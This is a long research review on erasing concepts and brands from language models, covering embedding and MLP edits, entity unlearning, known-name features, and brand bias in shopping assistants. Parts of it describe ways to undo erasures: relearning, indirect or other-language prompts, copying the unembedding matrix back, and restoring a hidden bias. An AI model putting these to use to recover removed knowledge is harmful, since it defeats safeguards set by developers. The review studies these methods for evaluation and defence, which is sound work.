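Their method, EMBER, takes the tokens that occur in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. It then approximates each token's embedding e as a sum of shared directions z, with a coefficient y for how much each contributes:

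e ≈ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + y₃z₃ + …

The method factorises a matrix into 100 directions for Gemma and 200 for Llama. Each direction can contribute to at most 1% of the tokens, which makes it more likely to represent something specific. For example, one direction might link "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort".

EMBER keeps directions that contribute more than twice as much, on average, to tokens found only in the concept sentences as to tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then describes what each direction's tokens have in common, using a prompt that doesn't name the concept to be erased. In a separate prompt, it judges whether the description fits that concept. This leaves an average of 1.7 directions per concept in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama.

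Finally, EMBER subtracts the concept's share from the embeddings:

e′ = e − δ × (the sum of the concept's directions, each times its coefficient)

If δ is 1, this removes exactly the share that the factorisation found. Suslik and colleagues tried values up to 200, and erasure improved rapidly until about 50. Like PISCES, EMBER therefore often reverses the concept's contribution rather than setting it to zero. It edits at most 86 tokens in Gemma and 174 in Llama, or less than 0.14% of the vocabulary.

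Using an SAE to find the directions worked much worse. For *Harry Potter*, a public SAE for Gemma had features for themes such as magic and witchcraft, while the factorisation found a direction shared by proper names such as "Hogwarts" and "Hermione". This is encouraging for brands, which are also proper names.

How a method changes the token embeddings matters, as well as which tokens it selects. On Llama, EMBER alone lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the target from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same embeddings lowered it only to 76.9%, and replacing them with the average embedding lowered it to 69.6%.

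Geva's earlier study found that the layers, not the raw embeddings, supply most of the information related to a name, so it may seem odd that the edit works. The edit may mainly block access to that information. The layers may still contain information about *Harry Potter* that the token "Hogwarts" no longer leads to, in which case a description made of unedited words could still retrieve it.

### Combining the two kinds of edit

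Suslik and colleagues designed EMBER as an addition to methods that edit MLP blocks. Their full method also factorises MLP activations and projects the concept's directions out of fewer than 5% of the neurons in either model. It edits both the vector a neuron uses to detect a pattern and the output vector it writes. Editing only the detecting vectors erased more than editing only the output vectors, but would have left the content of the output vectors in place.

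They tested 18 concepts with multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses should score about 25%:

| Method | Gemma, after erasure | Gemma, after relearning | Llama, after erasure | Llama, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 73.3% | – | 84.4% | – |
| RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 22.8% | 70% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 36.9% | 76% |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 22.2% | 47% |
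| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2% | 42% | 26.9% | 52% |
| Full method | 37.7% | about 44% | 29.1% | 35% |

The Llama result for the full method is the strongest evidence here that an erasure can last. After relearning, the model scores 10 points above chance, down from 59.4 before the edit. That is about 17% of its original advantage, compared with 76% for RMU and 86% for CRISP. On Gemma, CRISP with EMBER does slightly better than the full method.

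These figures can't be compared with the 65.4% for PISCES, which is a share of the original score on free-form questions. The retraining also made only two passes through a small set of paragraphs. Models treated with RMU or CRISP had stopped regaining knowledge by then, but someone trying to restore the target could train on more text, including text that contains the answers.

The full method reduced scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 54.2% to 51.0% on Gemma and from 65.0% to 60.4% on Llama. The MLP edit seems to cause most of this loss. On its own, it lowered the scores to 48.4% and 58.7%, so adding EMBER reduced the loss. The researchers chose EMBER's strength before the settings of the MLP edit, so the embedding edit may have let them use a gentler MLP edit. Accuracy on similar topics fell further, from 92.4% to 76.4% on Llama.

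The method edits tokens from English text, so a concept may remain accessible through its name in another language. It also leaves the unembedding matrix unchanged, because even small edits there ruined the model's writing. Gemma normally uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so anyone with the edited file could undo the edit by copying the unembedding matrix over the embeddings. Most newer models have separate matrices, which prevents this.

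### Prince Harry and Harry Potter

An edit to a token affects every sentence that contains it, whatever the sentence is about. To measure this effect, Suslik and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each edited token, using it in a context unrelated to the erased concept. They then compared the answers from before and after the edit, and the model that wrote the prompts rated each new answer as consistent, changed in meaning or incoherent.

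After the full method had erased *Harry Potter* from Gemma, the model responded with a request for context when asked who the main character in *Harry Potter* is. It still correctly described Prince Harry as the Duke of Sussex and could identify the Roman emperor Septimius Severus, who shares a name with the books' Severus Snape.

The models handled words worse when they belonged more exclusively to the erased concept. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose normally, but it treated "romance" as a style of music instead of a feeling and repeated itself endlessly when asked for a romantic film. Across all concepts, incoherent answers were concentrated on words that are common in the concept's Wikipedia article but rare elsewhere.

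Methods that do not edit embeddings showed the same pattern, so EMBER is not the only cause. For example, after CRISP erased gambling from Llama, the model answered a question about the blackjack oak, a tree, with a confused description of willow oaks. Erasing Amazon the retailer could similarly leave a model unable to discuss the Amazon river.

The Prince Harry example suggests that an edit can separate two meanings of one token, which removing a brand such as Nike would require. But the example was selected, and "Harry" is a common first name with many other uses, whereas "Adidas" has almost no meaning apart from the brand. Editing out "Adidas" might make the model incoherent whenever someone types the name, which would be worse for a company's chatbot than answering "I don't know".

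### Free answers and multiple choice

Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison. It suppresses what a model writes in free-form answers, they explain, but does poorly on multiple-choice questions. They report its results separately for eight concepts, with settings tuned for multiple choice:

| Method | Free answers, Gemma | Free answers, Llama | Multiple choice, Gemma | Multiple choice, Llama |
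|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0% | 74.5% | 74.2% | 86.2% |
| PISCES | 6.5% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 51.5% |
| RMU | 8.2% | 4.8% | 43.2% | 25.2% |
| CRISP | 2.5% | 5.5% | 28.7% | 38.3% |

After PISCES, Gemma can rarely produce the right answer itself, and by this test the method is about as effective as RMU. But Gemma still often picks the right answer from a list. It keeps 72% of its original advantage over guessing on that test, so most of the knowledge is still in the model.

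The choice of settings also matters. When the researchers tuned CRISP for free answers instead of multiple choice, its multiple-choice accuracy on Llama rose from 38.3% to 61.0%. PISCES's rose from 51.5% to 76.0%, while RMU's barely changed. Settings chosen for multiple choice also worked on free answers, but settings chosen for free answers usually didn't work on multiple choice. A good result on free answers is weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge.

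Free answers are still a suitable test for some purposes. A company that wants its chatbot to stop bringing up a competitor cares mainly about what the model writes unprompted, so PISCES might be good enough. A shopping assistant that ranks ten shoes from a catalogue is closer to a multiple-choice test, because the brand names are already in its input. An edit that only stops the model from producing "Nike" could leave its recognition of Nike, and any resulting bias, largely intact.

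A more direct approach is to inspect the weights. ConceptVectors, a benchmark by Hong and colleagues, identifies MLP output vectors that encode a concept, then checks whether an erasure has changed those vectors and whether the model still answers questions about it. If the answers disappear but the vectors stay the same, the model has probably learned not to use knowledge that is still in its weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that fine-tuning often leaves the relevant weights intact.

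The PISCES and EMBER studies both took concepts from ConceptVectors, but they judged their edits by the model's answers and by how easily it relearned the concepts. Checking the weights also has limits, because a method that directly edits the kind of vectors being checked, as PISCES does, should pass almost automatically, even if attention heads or other neurons still contain the same facts.

### Erasing one person at a time

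Golf and World War II are much broader topics than a brand. Studies of individual people are a closer comparison, since a person, like a company, has a name and a limited set of facts. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) define erasure of such an entity to mean that the model should not produce its name when given facts about it, or the facts when given its name.

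For Nike, this would mean that the model does not answer "Nike" when asked for a sportswear company named after a Greek goddess, or "Oregon" when asked where Nike has its headquarters. The definition exempts information already in the prompt, so a chatbot could still summarise a web page about Nike. Yamashita and colleagues have the model list its own facts about the target, then train it not to produce them. They ask for a new list in each round of training so that they can remove any facts that remain.

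Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, adapt a method for editing facts. To erase the actor Jackie Chan, they turn facts about him from the database Wikidata into prompts, reword the prompts and select the most informative, typically about 70. For each prompt, they compute a small vector that would make the model reply that it does not know.

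If a program computes these vectors separately, they can point in different directions, and the combined edit then removes some facts but misses others. The researchers therefore penalise each vector for producing an activation far from the average of the earlier ones. They then look for a change Δ to the MLP output weights W that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖(W + Δ)K_f − M_f‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K_r − M_r‖²

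K_f contains the inputs to these weights on prompts about Jackie Chan, and M_f contains the outputs that would lead the model to answer "I don't know". K_r and M_r contain the inputs and original outputs for unrelated text. The first term measures how far the edit falls short of its goal, and the second measures how much it changes the outputs for unrelated text.

One team erased 100 well-known people from Llama-3-8B, starting from the original model each time. Accuracy on questions about the target fell from 79.6% to 15.9%, and accuracy on closely related facts fell from 90.7% to 72.2%. MMLU scores only fell from 65.7% to 65.4%, so a test of general ability can miss the damage to related facts. For a brand, those would include facts about its competitors, founders and products.

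The form of the question mattered here too. After the edit, accuracy was 9% on simple questions about the target, but still 30% on multiple-choice questions and 23% on questions in other languages. Han and colleagues also found that the method works less well when the question doesn't name the person, which would be a problem for a request that refers to Nike only as "the Oregon firm with the swoosh".

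A company with several competitors would need to erase several entities from the same model. Han and colleagues erased five people in sequence and emphasise that earlier erasures remained effective. Their results also show damage to people they had not yet targeted. Erasing the first two people, one of whom was Bruce Lee, lowered accuracy on Jackie Chan from 81% to 57%. Accuracy on the fourth person had started at 85% and was down to 76% before Chan was erased, then fell to 26% afterwards. The fifth person was barely affected at that stage, so the damage is hard to predict. An engineer who removes Adidas and Puma would need to check what the model still knows about every brand that should stay.

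### Starting from nothing but a name

Many erasure methods need texts that contain what the model should forget. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, argue that it is risky to let the person who requests the erasure supply these texts. They may contain private information, and a malicious request could include material about someone else. With brands, a company could hide facts about a rival in a request to remove its own name.

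MAGE requires only the target's name, or the name with a short description. It prompts the model about the target ten times and extracts the people, places and works from its answers. Items that appear in at least two answers become nodes in a graph. MAGE then prompts the model about each of these items in connection with the target, which adds another layer of nodes.

Each link in this graph is weighted by how often the model mentions the two items together. MAGE follows random paths through the graph, favouring stronger links, and turns pairs of connected items into questions. If the target is Taylor Swift, "Which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014?" goes into the set to forget, while a similar question about Ed Sheeran goes into the set to keep. An existing unlearning method then trains the model on both sets.

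One such method, NPO, lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on questions about the target from 67.8% to 33.0%. It also lowered accuracy on related entities from 69.0% to 40.4%, so the training was not very selective. A simpler training method did less damage to related entities, but accuracy on the target was still 53.7%. These figures are averages over only eight people. The graph may be useful for finding out what a model associates with a brand, but this version removes an entity much less cleanly than the edit by Han's team.

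Li and colleagues varied the share of true statements in the training set from 0% to 100%, and surprisingly, the results barely changed. The answer to each question about the target is the target's name, so the training may mainly teach the model not to write that name. This would satisfy the first of Yamashita's two requirements more directly than the second. A brand owner who wants a model to forget false claims about a product would need to test for those claims separately.

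### What would differ for a brand

None of the 18 concepts in the EMBER study is a company or a product. The closest is *Harry Potter*, a protected name with a large merchandise business, and it was one of the more successful cases for PISCES. But *Harry Potter* has an unusually rich vocabulary of its own, including words like "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" that appear in few other contexts. A model's knowledge of Nike, by contrast, involves running, shoes, athletes and Oregon, and the model should still know about all of these after Nike is removed.

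EMBER's rule for choosing tokens could also exclude a brand's own name. The method edits a token only if it appears in the sentences about the concept and not in the neutral ones. If a neutral sentence contained "Apple" or "Shell", the method would leave that token unchanged. An engineer could override the rule, but would then have to check that the model can still produce text about fruit and seashells.

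For a lesser-known brand, the tools may find nothing specific enough to edit. PISCES needs an SAE feature for the target, and the uranium result shows what can happen when only broader features exist. A rare name made of several common word pieces may also have no embedding direction of its own. Training the model on questions about the brand, as MAGE does, may then be easier, but it carries a greater risk of also affecting similar companies.

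The engineer also has to decide what counts as part of the brand. Air Jordan is a Nike product line, a brand in its own right and part of Michael Jordan's biography. Leaving it intact gives the model an obvious way to recover Nike, but removing it too may damage what the model knows about basketball. The test questions need to reflect that decision and cover the brand, its closest competitors, and the people and places connected with it. The engineer should ask them in both free-form and multiple-choice versions, then ask them all again after retraining the model on ordinary text about the industry.

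## What does a model do with a name it can no longer recognise?

Users will still type a brand's name after an engineer suppresses it. The model may respond with a statement that the brand is unfamiliar, a request for context, invented facts, a description of something similar or an evasive answer. Whether it responds that the brand is unfamiliar or invents facts seems to depend largely on an internal signal that marks names as known or unknown. If an edit removes the facts about Nike but the signal still marks the name as known, the model is likely to make something up.

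The user can also bring the missing facts back, by pasting in a product page or asking the assistant to search the web.

### What the model writes instead

Earlier experiments produced several of these behaviours. Gemma responded with a request for context after the *Harry Potter* erasure, and named Madrid as the capital of China when its China component was switched off.

*Confess What You Know* (2026) compares several unlearning methods on one question about an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The original model had learned that Hsiao was part of the LGBTQ+ community. After unlearning with two of the methods, the model still repeated this in slightly different words. With an incomplete version of the paper's own method, it falsely answered that Hsiao "identifies as a female", and only with the full version did it say it was unsure. One question can't show how common each behaviour is, but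 it shows that the choice of method affects the model's answer.

Many evaluations count an invented answer as a success. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the goal is to imitate a model that never saw the data, and such a model might also guess wrongly. Han and colleagues set a stricter goal for their edit, which is that the model should admit it does not know. A refusal can also mislead evaluators. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, warns that a refusal may conceal intact knowledge.

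For a shop's chatbot, inventing facts about the brand is probably the worst outcome. A customer can look elsewhere after reading "I don't know that brand", but may believe a made-up price or safety recall.

### The signal for a known name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) searched for SAE features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it cannot. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about them, such as a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

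They then scored every feature at the last token of the name:

s = (share of known names on which it fires) − (share of unknown names on which it fires)

A feature that fires on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates. The team computed this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest, so it had to work for all four. They chose an unknown-name feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features in Gemma 2 2B were in the middle layers, from about layer 9.

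The known-name feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, while the unknown-name feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". As expected, the unknown-name feature fired more often, and the known-name feature less often, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model declined some of them without intervention, and almost all of them when the researchers added a large multiple of the unknown-name direction. Removing that direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model give a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

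The figure of almost 100% therefore comes from names the model did not recognise anyway. For famous names, the evidence is an example in which the model declined to give LeBron James's birthplace, and a finding that adding the unknown-name direction at a known name made later attention heads attend to that name less. Those heads carry facts to the end of the prompt, so adding the direction can keep the model from using facts that are still in its weights. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

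Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model decline to answer is on by default. When a question names Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities inhibits that circuit and Claude answers. The circuit stays on for an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, so Claude declines. Activating the known-answer features made Claude answer, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

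It was harder to make Claude treat a familiar name as unknown. Inhibiting the known-answer features only sometimes made it sound unsure about Jordan, and turning up the features for unfamiliar names did not make it refuse to answer. In Gemma, by contrast, the unknown-name feature had the stronger effect. An engineer who wants a model to say "I don't know Nike" would have to find out which intervention works in that model.

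### Losing the facts but not the familiarity

The mechanism in Claude sometimes fails even without any intervention. According to Anthropic, when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the known-entity feature can still switch off the default refusal, and Claude gives a plausible but made-up answer.

An erasure method could put a model in the same position. If both studies describe chat models in general, the likely replies about a suppressed brand are as follows:

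| Name still marked as known? | Facts still reachable from the name? | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The right answer |
| Yes | No | An invented answer |
| No | No | "I don't know" or a request for context |

This is an inference, since neither team edited out an entity and then checked these features. It suggests a risk with methods such as PISCES, which may leave the model's recognition of the name intact. It also depends on training, because developers have taught chat models to decline when they lack information, whereas a model without that training would normally guess.

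The model might also use a brand name's second meaning. It would still recognise "Nike" as the name of a goddess, so it might confidently answer a question about the company with mythology.

### Training a model to decline

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, measured how often models admit ignorance after unlearning, using questions about hazardous biology rather than names. The original model declined 1.85% of the questions. After the unlearning method RMU removed much of the knowledge, the model declined only 1.36%. In one example, it invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks. The rate may have stayed low because the original model rarely declined to begin with.

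The team then tried to train the model to decline. Ordinary training on "I don't know" answers raised refusals to 63.41%, but the model declined both the question and a simple follow-up only 26.17% of the time. Their method, ReVa, takes 20 prompts that the model already declines, extracts the direction they share, and trains the model to produce that direction on the target text. The refusal rate was 60.86% at first and 45.42% after the follow-up. When they started from a different unlearning method, BLUR, the rates were 64.31% and 63.00%, so the model kept almost all of its refusals after the follow-up.

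Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more honest than it is. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as option E, and models trained with gradient ascent, which pushes down the probability of the target text, chose it often. But they chose E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the team shuffled the options, the models chose each sentence about 20% of the time, as random guessing among five options would. A test of a suppressed brand would need the same control.

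### Making a famous name look unknown

The features that Ferrando's team found also give an eraser something to aim for. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define forgetting as a state in which the target's activations look like those of an unknown entity. They collect features that fire mostly on known names and features that fire mostly on invented ones. They then train the model on nothing but the target's name, to minimise this loss at its last token:

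loss = Σ max(z + 1, 0) over known-name features + Σ max(1 − z, 0) over unknown-name features

Here z is a feature's reading before the SAE turns low values into zero. A known-name feature with a reading of 3 adds 4 to the loss, and adds nothing once its reading is −1 or lower. An unknown-name feature adds nothing once its reading is 1 or higher. Training therefore has a natural end point. Gradient ascent often ruins a model partly because it lacks one.

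The researchers erased 100 real people and counted how often the model's output contained the right answer:

| Model | Target, before | Target, after | Target, best other method | Other knowledge, before | Other knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 46.8% | 56.9% | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.1% | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

The method is selective, but the models still produce about half of the facts, partly because the team stopped training with each method before accuracy on other knowledge fell by more than 10%. The score also doesn't distinguish between "I don't know" and a false answer, so we can't tell whether the model now declines to answer, as it would for a name it had never learned.

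For 20 of these people, the team trained Llama until the right answers had disappeared or the training limit was reached. They then used the logit lens, as Geva's team had done, to count the words related to the person at the name's last token. Gradient ascent left this count almost unchanged even though the answers had gone. It partly switched off the known-name features but did not switch on the unknown-name ones. The new method did both, and greatly reduced the count in the middle and later layers.

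This test uses only the name, so it can't show whether a description would still lead the model to the same facts. Yamashita and colleagues tested only people and left organisations to future work, so the method has no results for brands.

### A trace after the answers have gone

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tried to measure what remains of a person once a model stops naming them. Their method, ERUF, has three steps:

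1. The researchers find the target's direction by comparing average MLP activations on prompts about the target with those on other prompts, mostly about other people.
2. While the model runs, a small module weakens that direction whenever an activation lies unusually far along it.
3. The researchers train a small addition to the weights that reproduces the module's effect, so they can then remove the module.

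They report two measures. One is the share of replies that contain the target's name. The other, EL10, covers up to ten words associated with the target and the first ten tokens of the reply:

EL10 = probability of those words after erasure / probability before

An EL10 of 0.05 means that the words are 20 times less likely than before. A value above 1 means that they have become more likely, even if the reply never includes the name. Results varied widely between models:

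| Model | Replies that name the target | EL10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.10% | 0.052 |
| Llama 3B | 0.00% | 3.06 |
| Qwen 8B | 3.33% | 11.03 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.52% | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6% | 15.39 |

Llama 3B appeared from its replies to have forgotten the target completely, but the probability it assigned to words associated with the target had tripled. A brand owner who only searched the replies for "Nike" would miss this increase.

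Mahmood and colleagues call EL10 a proxy for internal activation, but it is calculated from the model's output probabilities and does not measure activations directly. It is still more sensitive than reading the replies. ERUF's training also directly penalises the tokens of the target's name, some of which can be among the ten words, so a low EL10 may partly reflect training on something close to the test.

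Questions that leave out or disguise the name provide better evidence. On a set of indirect and adversarial prompts, Llama-3.1-8B revealed the target 63.89% of the time before ERUF was applied and 20.15% afterward. When the prompt only described the person, the rate fell from 69.71% to 21.26%. After ReGLU, a rival method, the name appeared in only 1.52% of ordinary replies, but the same indirect prompts recovered the target 72.12% of the time, more often than before the erasure.

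ERUF worked less well in other languages, where recovery was still 32.81%. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in five languages, partly because earlier work had found that forgetting in one language does not always carry over to others. ERUF also suppressed some related musicians that it was supposed to preserve. Suppressing a brand could similarly suppress a competitor.

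### Hidden behind a threshold

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) examines why training would hide an entity rather than delete it, using a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, lie in exactly opposite directions along one line, so removing B's direction also removes A's. The researchers trained the network to stop reconstructing B but keep reconstructing the rest.

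The network can do this without changing the shared direction by lowering the bias, a constant added to B's score before the ReLU. For example, if B's score is 0.6 and the bias is −0.9, the total is −0.3 and the ReLU outputs zero. Restoring the bias to −0.1 raises the output to 0.5.

In 100 such networks, restoring this one number raised the average detection score for B from 0.505 to 0.815. The score is the chance that the network rates a random input with B above a random input without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Recovery was only partial, since at a false-alarm rate of about 1% the restored networks detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

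Hiding B did not make the reconstruction of A less accurate, but removing the shared direction more than doubled A's reconstruction error. If Nike and Adidas overlap inside a language model, training that protects Adidas may also tend to hide Nike rather than delete it.

These networks had a fixed first layer, which guaranteed that B's signal survived there. When the researchers let that layer change at the same rate as the rest, the signal almost vanished. Restoring the bias then gave a score of 0.501, and a linear classifier did little better, at 0.511. But a more flexible classifier based on decision trees still scored 0.722, so a failed attempt to recover the signal does not prove that it was deleted.

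Samanta and colleagues say they have not shown the same process in large language models. Their method for restoring B also requires a saved copy of the old bias, which someone who downloads an edited model might not have.

### When a shopper brings the brand back

Suppose a shop's assistant runs on a model from which an engineer has removed Nike, and a customer wants to know about one of its running shoes. The customer can type the name, paste in the product page, or ask the assistant to search the web:

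| Customer's action | String | Recognition | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types the name | Restored | Only if the edit left it intact | Not restored |
| Pastes the product page | Restored | Perhaps, through the page's description of the company | Those on the page |
| Asks for a web search | Restored if the results contain it | Perhaps, as with the page | Those in the results |

This table is inference. Experiments have closely tested only one part of it, whether a model can use facts restored in the prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) used versions of Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B that had learned about invented authors. They applied six unlearning methods to 5% of these authors, then asked about them with the answer included in the prompt.

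All six methods made the models worse at answering questions from facts given in the prompt. On Gemma, the loss ranged from 15.5% to 100%. In one example, the prompt explained how the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti brings his native Kuwait into his French writing. Only one of the six edited models then answered correctly, and the one treated with RMU repeated the syllable "den". These methods penalise the model for producing the facts, and the effect seems to carry over to prompts that state them. If Nike were suppressed this way, a customer who pasted in its product page might get nonsense about the shoe it describes.

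Peng and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the edited model for answering as the original would when the facts are in the prompt. Across three unlearning methods, the average score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. The models' ability to answer without the facts in the prompt changed by only two or three percentage points on average. An engineer can therefore make a model forget a fact but still use it when it appears in the prompt, at least for invented authors in fairly small models.

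Whether the model will recognise Nike is less predictable. The page may introduce Nike as a sportswear company, which is enough for the model to discuss it as it would any company it had just read about. But the page may also mention the swoosh, Air Jordan and Oregon, and any of these could prompt the model to recall knowledge that the edit failed to remove. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasising the right keywords in a prompt can recover supposedly forgotten knowledge. The model might then give the customer facts about Nike that are not on the page, without the retraining that a relearning test involves.

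A runtime change would probably behave differently. Projecting out a Nike direction at every token would also change how the model reads the page, but information about the price and the type of sole should mostly lie along other directions and remain available to the model. A filter on the output would still block any reply that names the brand.

An assistant with web search first has to detect that it needs to search. If the model marks "Nike" as unknown, it will probably search or ask for help. If the name still seems familiar but the model has lost the facts, it may answer without searching and invent them. A model that can't write "Nike" may also produce a useless query, unless the software copies the customer's own words. Once the results arrive, the situation is much the same as with a pasted page.

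A company that wants to keep a competitor out of its chatbot would therefore have to filter the search results as well as change the model. If it lets the results through, the chatbot has less stored information to check them against and might accept a counterfeiter's page about Nike shoes that the original model would have flagged as suspicious.

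## Would suppressing brands make recommendations impartial?

A simple test of whether a shopping assistant is impartial is to change only the brand name on a product page and see whether the product keeps its rank. Current models fail this test, mainly because they favour names they recognise.

Suppressing one brand would probably not make recommendations impartial. The model would then treat that brand as an unknown name while its rivals stayed familiar, so it would favor the rivals instead. Removing an attribute such as fame from every brand at once looks more promising, since a similar method has worked for race and gender in hiring. But nobody seems to have tried either approach on brands and measured the effect on recommendations.

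### A known name wins the ties

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products and asked for a recommendation. One product had a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names that the models did not recognise. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, so an impartial model would pick the real brand about 10% of the time. The models picked it in all 670 valid trials.

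This dominance mostly disappeared once the products differed. When an invented brand had better specifications than the real brand, the models chose the real brand in only 3% of trials. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needs an extra 0.075 stars, a 7.3% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews to be chosen half the time. The same pattern appeared with Anker cables and Duracell batteries.

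The models included in the average differed widely. With the smallest rating advantage in the test, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. Larger rating advantages never raised its win rate with Claude much above 42%.

Across all conditions, brand explained 1.2% of the variation in ranking, compared with 82.4% for price, rating and reviews. The 1.2% is a poor measure of how much brands matter in an ordinary shop, because it depends on how much the products in the experiment differed. When every product was very good or very bad, the name hardly mattered. Among products of medium quality, the real brand ranked 1.5 on average, and the invented ones 5.6. The name counts most when products are about equally good, and shoppers often compare products like that.

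Suppose an engineer suppresses CeraVe and repeats the test with identical products. If the suppression works, the model is choosing among ten unknown names, and CeraVe should win about one trial in ten. The choice might still depend on something irrelevant, such as a product's place in the list, which explained 6.5% of the variation in ranking.

If the other nine products come from real rivals, CeraVe is the only name the model does not recognise. In this experiment, no unknown name beat a known one when the products were identical, so CeraVe would probably lose to any rival with an equally good product. To avoid this, the engineer would have to suppress every brand in the catalogue equally well, which would be hard because the methods work on some names and fail on others.

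Brand knowledge also gives a model some protection against advertising copy. When Chu and Hou added claims such as an invented clinical trial to the description of one unknown brand, the models chose it 73% of the time, although its specifications were no better. When all nine unknown brands made such claims, the models went back to choosing the real brand in 94% of trials. A model that no longer recognised the real brand would lose this protection.

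### Does more fame help a brand that the model already knows?

Comparing CeraVe with invented names can't show whether a very famous brand has an advantage over a moderately famous one. Two later studies looked at this, and their results seem to conflict.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) audited GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar as search engines. They asked 80 shopping questions in Italian about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for it on Google. The engines mentioned the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

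Letting the engines search the web did not reduce this bias. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without web search, and in 0.89 more with it. One reason may be that the model's own knowledge shapes the search. In travel, GPT-5.5's first query included 45% of the most popular brands that the model later mentioned, compared with 7% of the least popular.

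Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found little sign of popularity bias. They asked six models to recommend up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise, repeating each request 40 times per model with web search off. Craftsman, Black+Decker, L.L.Bean and Braun never appeared. Outside cruises, a brand's salience, a measure of how readily it comes to consumers' minds, had little relation to how prominently the models recommended it.

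The two teams probably disagree mainly because they mean different things by popularity. Malthouse and colleagues based their conclusion on salience figures from Kantar, a market research company. They also collected Google search data, which had a correlation of 0.63 with how prominently the models recommended a brand. The Italian audit measured popularity by Google searches, and by that measure models favour popular brands in both studies. The measures are not identical, because the second study's search data covered the brand name together with the product category and so partly reflect interest in that brand's drills or jackets.

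The choice of brands may also matter. The audit included a brand only if at least one engine had mentioned it at least five times in its sector. It would therefore miss a famous brand that the engines ignored, as the six models ignored Craftsman, and this would make the link with popularity look too strong. It also leaves out obscure brands that the engines ignored, which would make the link look too weak. Malthouse and colleagues drew most of their brands from market data, so they could see which ones the models left out. But salience figures exist only for leading brands, so a comparison based on them can easily miss the gap between those brands and the rest.

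A second experiment by Monaco and colleagues separates fame from recognition. Four models ranked five real product pages, and the researchers changed the names on one of them:

| Change to the page | Places gained, out of five |
|---|---|
| True brand and product names instead of invented ones | 0.44 |
| True brand instead of an invented one, both with an invented product name | 0.30 |
| Lesser-known real brand instead of an invented one | 0.19 |
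| Better-known real brand instead of a lesser-known one | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Same facts, rewritten to appeal to AI search engines | 0.02 (could be chance) |

Any real brand did better than an invented one, but extra fame made no clear difference. Popular brands still got more mentions in the audit, perhaps because models recall famous brands more readily. When a model is given a brand's page, the brand's advantage seems to depend mainly on whether the model recognizes its name. Suppressing the brand would remove this advantage, and its pages would probably drop by a fraction of a place.

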